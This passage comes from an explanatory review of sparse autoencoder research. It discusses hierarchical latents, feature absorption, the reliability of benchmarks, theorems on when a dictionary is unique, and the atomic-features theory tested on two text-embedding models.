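The ordinary TopK autoencoder already contained sensible groups, whose children were more specific than their parents and similar to one another. But its parents seldom had an active child, and the strengths of parents and children were inconsistent. Nesting the widths reduced absorption but left mostly general latents, with no clear difference in level between parent and child. Nesting the activity produced the deepest hierarchy and more consistent firing, but about 1,700 of its latents overlapped heavily with a sibling, so some of this depth may come from near-duplicates.

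In the gated design, parents were active whenever their children were, as its structure requires. But the children were usually less specific than their parents, and the paper's examples include children for which the images that activate them most strongly have nothing obvious in common. Muchane and colleagues had found many sensible groups in Gemma-2-2B, so the design's performance may depend on the model or the training settings.

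Soft absorption appeared in every design that produced a hierarchy, with a substantial number of parents weakening as their children strengthened. The 90 per cent rule excludes most cases of hard absorption before scoring, so the comparison gives little evidence of how common those are. A parent may also be weaker than its child without absorption, because the network represents the child more strongly, as seems to happen with "short". But that wouldn't explain why a parent weakens as its child strengthens.

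The main trends were similar for all three image models, which suggests that they come mostly from the autoencoders' training. The image models still influence which concepts are grouped together. For example, one parent latent for CLIP covers both swimming pools and billiard tables, apparently because CLIP learned from captioned images and "pool" can refer to both.

### Whether the usual scores can be trusted

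Most evaluations of autoencoders for language models use indirect scores. One is sparse probing, which measures how well a classifier can detect a concept from a few latents. Two others are the intervention tests that Jin and colleagues used to evaluate C2R. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that all three scores are very noisy for Gemma-2-2B. Small differences between designs are therefore hard to interpret without training each design many times.

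Repeated training can reduce that noise, but it can't show whether a score measures the right thing. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) checks this directly by training autoencoders on the *SynthSAEBench* data, calculating the same three scores, and comparing them with how closely the latents match the true features. If a score doesn't rise with the closeness of that match, a design can do well on it without finding better features.

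A simpler control is to score a dictionary that has learned very little. Shi and colleagues report that Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting values. These scored close to fully trained autoencoders on several common evaluations, so good scores on such evaluations are weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's features. When the true features are known, a random dictionary is easy to recognise. In the 768 dimensions of *SynthSAEBench*, a random direction has a cosine similarity of only about 0.15 with the closest true feature, while a correct latent would have a similarity of 1.

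## When the features are unique, and the claim that split parents return, 2025 to 2026

Unlike artificial data, a language model's activations don't come with a list of the true features. The nearest substitute is a proof that only one dictionary can describe the activations with a given small number of active latents. Such theorems predate sparse autoencoders, but in October 2026 three researchers used a new one to challenge the usual account of feature splitting. They predict that a parent latent that disappears as the dictionary grows will return once the dictionary is large enough.

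### What makes a sparse code unique

In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) assume that every data point is a sum of at most k directions from a fixed list, each multiplied by some number. They ask when this is the only list that can reproduce the data exactly with at most k directions per point, ignoring changes in the order or scale of the directions.

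First, every point must have at most one description that uses k or fewer directions. This holds if any 2k of the directions are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. The earlier network whose third feature had the direction (blue + triangle)/√2 fails this test with k = 2, because that feature alone can produce the same activation as blue and triangle together. Randomly chosen directions rarely fail it, even when they far outnumber the dimensions, as long as the number of dimensions exceeds a constant times k log(m/k), where m is the number of directions.

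The data must also contain enough combinations of features. With k = 2, all inputs that contain only blue and triangle lie in one plane, and all inputs that contain only blue and square lie in another. The two planes meet in a line, which is the blue direction. Suppose a second dictionary also rebuilds the data exactly with at most two directions at a time. Given enough examples from a plane, some pair of the second dictionary's directions must rebuild several of them, so that pair spans the same plane. Once all the planes match, the lines where they meet match too, and the two dictionaries are the same.

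Hillar and Sommer prove that k + 1 random examples of every possible combination of k features are enough to make the features unique. For 16,384 features taken two at a time, that is about 400 million examples. Taken 32 at a time, they form more than 10⁹⁹ combinations, and no training set has close to that many examples, though far fewer may be enough in practice.

With a strict hierarchy, more data doesn't help, because every input with a labrador also contains the dog direction. The data can determine the plane that contains "dog" and "labrador", and other breeds can determine the dog direction within it. But nothing determines the labrador direction, since labrador plus any multiple of dog would fit the data equally well.

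### Correct directions with the wrong activations

The theorem covers any procedure that reconstructs the data exactly with at most k directions. A sparse autoencoder has to find the activations in a single pass, which is harder. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study a simple version with the same directions in the encoder and decoder and no offsets or L1 penalty. They assume that features occur independently, and that features sharing dimensions point away from one another in regular shapes, such as opposed pairs or triangles. They prove that, under these assumptions, the network's own feature directions are an optimal dictionary.

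The activations can still be wrong. One example from Cui and colleagues has the same geometry as the earlier example, where the directions for Arabic script, DNA sequences and chess notation are at 120 degrees to one another. If the three features have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the encoder's scores are 0.3, 0 and −0.3, so only the Arabic latent fires, at less than half the true strength. Cui and colleagues call the weakened activation feature shrinking and the missing ones feature vanishing.

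The autoencoder only partly causes this failure. The three directions add up to zero, so strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 give exactly the same activation. The network's arrangement of the directions therefore hides the chess feature. The single-pass encoder also misses DNA again.

Cui and colleagues prove that the autoencoder recovers the features when they are extremely sparse, meaning that almost every input with any features has just one. The solution is also unique when there are exactly as many latents as features. The result requires that no two feature directions have a positive cosine similarity, which allows at most twice as many features as dimensions. It also doesn't cover a strict hierarchy, because an input with the labrador feature always has the dog feature too, however rare labradors are.

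For less sparse data, Cui and colleagues propose weighting the reconstruction error so that errors in the more polysemantic entries of the activation count less. They report that this makes latents more interpretable. The weighting can't restore information that the activation has lost.

### One dictionary with two codes

Nelson and colleagues prove that two autoencoders can share a dictionary, reconstruct every input equally well and still activate different latents. They prove this by constructing such a dictionary. With two active latents, it could contain "blue", "triangle" and two directions between them, proportional to blue + 0.5 triangle and 0.5 blue + triangle. An input with both features at strength 1 is the sum of the first two directions. It is also the sum of the other two, scaled equally. Both descriptions are exact and use two latents, so they have the same TopK loss.

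The theorem shows only that such dictionaries exist. Its construction places all the directions in a k-dimensional space, which is an extreme case. It also allows negative activations, which most autoencoders don't. The slanted pair needs a negative activation to represent blue alone, so a ReLU autoencoder could use it only for inputs between the two slanted directions.

Nelson and colleagues also prove that two autoencoders must have nearly the same dictionary and activations, apart from order and sign, under three conditions. Both must reconstruct every input with little error, their inputs must be varied enough, and their dictionaries must keep latents from imitating one another. Unlike the condition in Hillar and Sommer's theorem, the last condition applies only to the combinations of latents that occur on pairs of real inputs, so researchers can estimate it from data. While checking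 the proof in Lean, a system that verifies each logical step, Nelson and colleagues found that one of their original assumptions about the data was too weak, so they repaired the proof with a stronger one.

A strict parent and child violate another of the theorem's assumptions, which is that for each latent, there must be two inputs that share only that latent. Two inputs that activate "labrador" would also share "dog", so the theorem doesn't apply to a dictionary with a separate latent for each.

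Guided by this theory, Nelson and colleagues made three cumulative changes to the TopK autoencoder. They allowed negative activations, then added a penalty on latents that resemble one another, and then replaced the single-pass encoder with one that refines its output in five steps. The table compares runs with 4,096 latents and different random seeds. "Directions" is the average similarity of matched directions. "Active sets" is the number of latents active in both runs on an input, divided by the number active in either.

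| Design | Artificial data: directions | Artificial data: active sets | Pythia-160m: directions | Pythia-160m: active sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Negative activations allowed | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Plus penalty on imitation | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Plus five-step encoder | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

On Pythia-160m, the directions had an average similarity of 0.81 between runs, but the activations differed greatly. Each autoencoder had 40 active latents, so an overlap score of 0.40 means that two runs shared only about 23 of them on a typical input. The five-step encoder almost eliminated disagreement between runs on randomly generated features, but on Pythia it gave the least agreement and the best reconstruction. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the training process is now the main obstacle.

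### Atoms in place of splitting features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, start from a precise form of the linear representation hypothesis. They assume that a model has M atomic features, or atoms, each with its own direction, and that the model represents a text as the sum of at most K of these directions, each multiplied by a positive strength. They also require that no combination of up to 2K directions comes close to cancelling out, which is a stronger form of Hillar and Sommer's independence condition.

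The paper's first theorem compares the atoms with other exact dictionaries that satisfy the same condition. If every combination of K atoms occurs with sufficiently varied strengths, none of these dictionaries, whatever its size, can describe all inputs with fewer than K active latents. A dictionary with even one direction fewer than the atoms must sometimes use at least 2K active latents.

The theorem is compatible with the earlier example, where nine latents for combinations of colour and shape replaced six separate ones and halved the number active. Every feature in that example had strength 1. If strengths vary independently, any finite set of combined latents leaves an error, because each latent covers only one ratio of strengths. The theorem therefore depends on the strengths of real features varying independently. It also does not cover wider dictionaries that use K or more active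 latents, and its condition on directions excludes a dictionary with "blue", "triangle" and their exact combination.

The second theorem, the recovery principle, concerns dictionaries with fewer latents than atoms. Such a dictionary should contain the most common atoms, and widening it should add rarer ones without losing the ones it already has. This prediction conflicts with the view that wider dictionaries keep replacing broad latents with narrower ones.

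The proof extends the argument about intersecting planes. If a dictionary accurately reconstructs inputs that contain a particular set of atoms, some set of K latents must span nearly the same space as those atoms. Comparing the sets that contain a given atom then isolates the latent for that atom. This requires that, for every pair of atoms, each sometimes occurs without the other.

### How much the recovery principle guarantees

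For a dictionary of width m, let T(m) be the summed frequencies of all the atoms that are rarer than the m commonest. The theorem guarantees recovery of an atom with frequency p if

p ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. If frequency falls as one over rank squared, T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m. The atom of rank i then qualifies if 1/i² is at least C/m, so the guarantee covers about

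√(m/C)

atoms. A dictionary 100 times as wide has only ten times as many guaranteed atoms. At a width of 131,072, √m is 362, even before dividing by √C.

In general, if frequency falls as 1/rank^α, with α above 1, the number of guaranteed atoms grows as m^(1 − 1/α). The exponent approaches zero as α approaches 1. Michaud and colleagues described concept frequencies as close to 1/rank. In that case, the guarantee covers almost no atoms until the dictionary is nearly wide enough for all of them.

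The constant C is also a problem. With K = 32, the smallest number of active latents in Peng and colleagues' experiments, the constants in their proof make C larger than 10²⁹⁰⁰, so the theorem, taken literally, guarantees no atoms at any practical width. A more careful proof might give a much smaller C. Peng and colleagues call the guarantee fairly weak and report that autoencoders in their simulations recovered far more atoms than it requires.

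The theorem also assumes that the trained dictionary's error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible at its width, and it doesn't restrict the encoder to a single pass. It doesn't show that ordinary training will find such a dictionary. In Plascencia's runs, autoencoders reconstructed artificial data almost perfectly even though few of their latents were correct, which shows that low error alone doesn't ensure correct latents when too many latents are active.

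### Why a parent might disappear and return

The recovery principle requires that each atom sometimes occur without any given other atom. A strict hierarchy violates this condition, so Peng and colleagues prove a separate version for families of one parent and two children. In these families, exactly one child is present whenever the parent is, and the strengths of both vary. A wide enough dictionary then has one latent that fires on almost exactly the parent's cases, and one for each child.

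This version guarantees when the latents fire but not their directions, because the data don't determine the child's direction. For any positive number t, a labrador with "dog" at strength a and "labrador" at strength b has the same activation under either description:

a dog + b labrador = (a + tb) dog + b (labrador − t dog)

The same latents are active on both sides, but removing the "labrador" latent would have a different effect on each, as in the earlier comparison of two runs.

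A small example shows the predicted loss and return of the parent. Suppose every dog is either a labrador or a poodle, both are equally common, and the directions for dog, labrador and poodle are perpendicular. The parent and child strengths vary uniformly and independently between 0 and 1.

| Latents for the family | Active latents allowed | Average squared error | One latent fires on all dogs |
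|---|---|---|---|
| One blend of all three features | 1 | 0.22 | Yes |
| "Dog + labrador" and "dog + poodle" | 1 | 0.08 | No |
| "Dog", "labrador" and "poodle" | 1 | 0.17 | No |
| "Dog", "labrador" and "poodle" | 2 | 0 | Yes |

With one latent for the family, the autoencoder learns a blend that fires on all dogs. With two, it does better by giving each breed its own latent, so the general latent disappears. Peng and colleagues call this stage mesoscale feature splitting. With three latents and two active at once, the autoencoder can exactly represent the parent feature (dog) and both children (the breeds).

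The third row of the table shows why width isn't enough. If only one latent can be active, separate atoms give twice the error of the two combined latents, so training doesn't favor bringing the parent back. The autoencoder would use a third latent for another mixture of a parent and child.

### Persistence and sharing in two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two text-embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. These models turn a whole text into a single vector so that texts can be compared by meaning. Peng and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on about 90 million vectors, with widths from 512 to 131,072. They increased the number of active latents with width, from 32 in the narrowest dictionaries to 128 in the two widest.

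They first checked whether latents persist as the dictionary widens. At width 4,096, 72.6 per cent of the Gemini directions and 69.4 per cent of the Nemotron directions had a match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in each of the five wider dictionaries. Comparing activations instead gave 59.7 and 66.4 per cent. More common latents were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

Two Gemini autoencoders of width 4,096, trained from different random seeds, shared 87 per cent of their directions, so differences between runs may account for much of the loss across widths. At width 32,768, two runs shared only 54.5 per cent. This instability is consistent with the theory, which guarantees agreement only on common atoms, but the theory doesn't explain which rarer latents each run finds.

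These matches are also too loose to rule out absorption. The earlier "dog" latent that had stopped firing on labradors would still count as persistent by either measure.

Peng and colleagues next compared autoencoders trained on different text, such as datasets built from Wikipedia and datasets without it. At width 16,384, between 26 and 59 per cent of directions matched. As a baseline, they used principal component analysis, an older method that finds perpendicular directions of greatest variation. At most 15 per cent of its directions matched, and the median was 1 per cent.

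This suggests that sparse dictionaries depend less on the particular data, but it doesn't show that the shared latents are atoms, since common combinations of features can recur too. The Gemini and Nemotron autoencoders also shared some latents. At the largest width, about 11,000 of 131,072 latents had activations that correlated at 0.7 or higher across the two models, including latents for trade tariffs and mechanical bearings.

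### The return of the letter "a"

Peng and colleagues tested hierarchies using labelled categories from three areas: one-letter and two-letter word prefixes, continents and countries for a list of cities, and six levels of biological classification from kingdom to genus. For each category, they selected the latent and activation threshold with the best F1 score on one part of the data and measured the score on the rest. At every level, the average score was highest at a width of 65,536 or 131,072. The number of parents and children recovered together also rose with width.

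The clearest case of a parent disappearing and returning is the prefix "a" in the Gemini autoencoders. For each two-letter prefix, the next table shows the share of words on which the main "a" latent fires.

| Width | Active latents | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

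At width 2,048, separate latents cover most words that begin with "ab", "ap" or "as". The direction of the "ab" latent is roughly 0.85 times the widest dictionary's "ab" direction plus 0.36 times its "a" direction. This is the absorption pattern that Chanin and colleagues found with "short". In the widest dictionary, the general latent covers nearly all the words again, and the narrower latents fire alongside it.

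But the number of active latents also rose from 32 to 128. When Peng and colleagues trained narrower dictionaries with 128 active latents, the parent was no longer lost. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents. This fits the evidence from artificial data that too low an L0 makes latents mix features. The "a" example therefore doesn't show that greater width brings back a lost parent, because the parent wasn't lost in the narrower dictionaries when they had enough active latents. The comparison skipped some widths, including 2,048, so it could have missed a loss limited to those widths.

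The results still contradict the idea that a wider dictionary must lose its general latents. In the widest Gemini dictionary, Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs in which one latent (the parent) fired in most of the cases where another (the child) did. One chain runs from food to potatoes to hash browns, and another from music to jazz to John Coltrane. The parent had to fire on at least about 70 per cent of the child's cases, so some parents may still miss a substantial share of them. The two chains are selected examples with sensible descriptions, so they don't show how many of the pairs are real hierarchies.

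Peng and colleagues describe latents in narrower dictionaries as "molecules" made of atoms. For example, one latent at width 4,096 responds to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. In the widest dictionary, these have separate latents.

The analysis uses the widest dictionary's latents as proxies for atoms, so it can't show that those latents are indivisible. Leask and colleagues had earlier decomposed a wide dictionary's latents into more general parts, such as a scientist component in a latent for Einstein. Peng and colleagues decompose a narrow dictionary's latents into those of a wide one. Both decompositions can succeed even if the model uses neither set of parts as its features.

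### Why the two results on hierarchy differ

Dorrell proves that separate parent and child latents are unstable, while Peng and colleagues prove that a large enough dictionary recovers both. The results are compatible because they use different losses. Dorrell's loss includes an L1 penalty on the size of activations. Peng and colleagues fix the maximum number of active latents at the true number of features and measure only reconstruction error.

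For example, a labrador might be represented by "dog" at strength 0.8 and "labrador" at 0.5. Separate latents would have activations of 0.8 and 0.5, for an L1 penalty of 1.30. If the "labrador" latent's direction instead includes half as much of the dog direction as of the labrador direction, its activation at unit length is 0.56, and the "dog" latent's activation drops to 0.55. The reconstruction is still exact and the L1 penalty falls to 1.11, but two latents are active in both cases. The change therefore lowers Dorrell's loss and leaves the loss used by Peng and colleagues unchanged.

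The change increases reconstruction error on other inputs. If "dog" has strength 0.2 and "labrador" 0.9, the "dog" latent would need a negative activation to cancel the dog direction that the "labrador" latent adds. If the loss includes only reconstruction error, it is therefore higher for the absorbing dictionary. With an L1 penalty, a very small shift towards absorption still lowers the loss, because the penalty falls for every labrador while the error rises for only a few of them, and only slightly.

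Full absorption lets another latent be active, but this helps only when the limit on active latents is too low, as in the TopK experiment by Chanin and colleagues. A theorem that sets this limit at the true number of features therefore removes the main reason for absorption under TopK.

This affects the advice Peng and colleagues draw from their theory. They attribute the cluster of San Francisco latents in Claude 3 Sonnet to a sparsity penalty that was too high. The autoencoders for that model used a version of the L1 penalty that multiplies each activation by the length of its latent's direction. Dorrell shows that this version has the same solutions as the usual one, apart from scale. Weakening the penalty could reduce the pressure to combine features, but no penalty above zero makes a strict parent and child stable. Fixing the number of active latents removes that instability, but the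 researcher then has to choose the number, and nobody knows the true one for a real model.

### What embedding models leave open

An embedding summarises a complete text in one vector. A language model has a separate activation for each token at each layer, and these activations also carry intermediate results that later layers use. The activations may contain more features at once than an embedding does, features with more complicated shapes, or features that matter only for the next step of a computation. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the theory next on the residual stream, the running activation that a language model passes from layer to layer.

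The labelled tests also depended on how the researchers presented the text. For prefixes, they embedded each word by itself. For cities, they embedded questions such as which continent a city is in, because no dictionary reliably detected the continent without such a question. The tests therefore show that an embedding can make a hierarchy available to single latents when the input makes it relevant, but not that a language model keeps the hierarchy active while it reads ordinary text. The researchers also didn't test whether changing a latent changes a model's behavior.

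The theory predicts a parent latent that is both complete and precise. The first-letter results on Gemma-2-2B give a reason for caution, because a higher L0 closed the gaps in the main latents only as those latents became less specific.

The Gemma comparison doesn't refute the theory, because the dictionaries may have been too narrow, or the wrong L0 may have mixed their features. A direct test would be to train autoencoders of many widths on a language model's residual stream, vary L0 separately at each width, and measure missed cases and false alarms for the same parent and child features.
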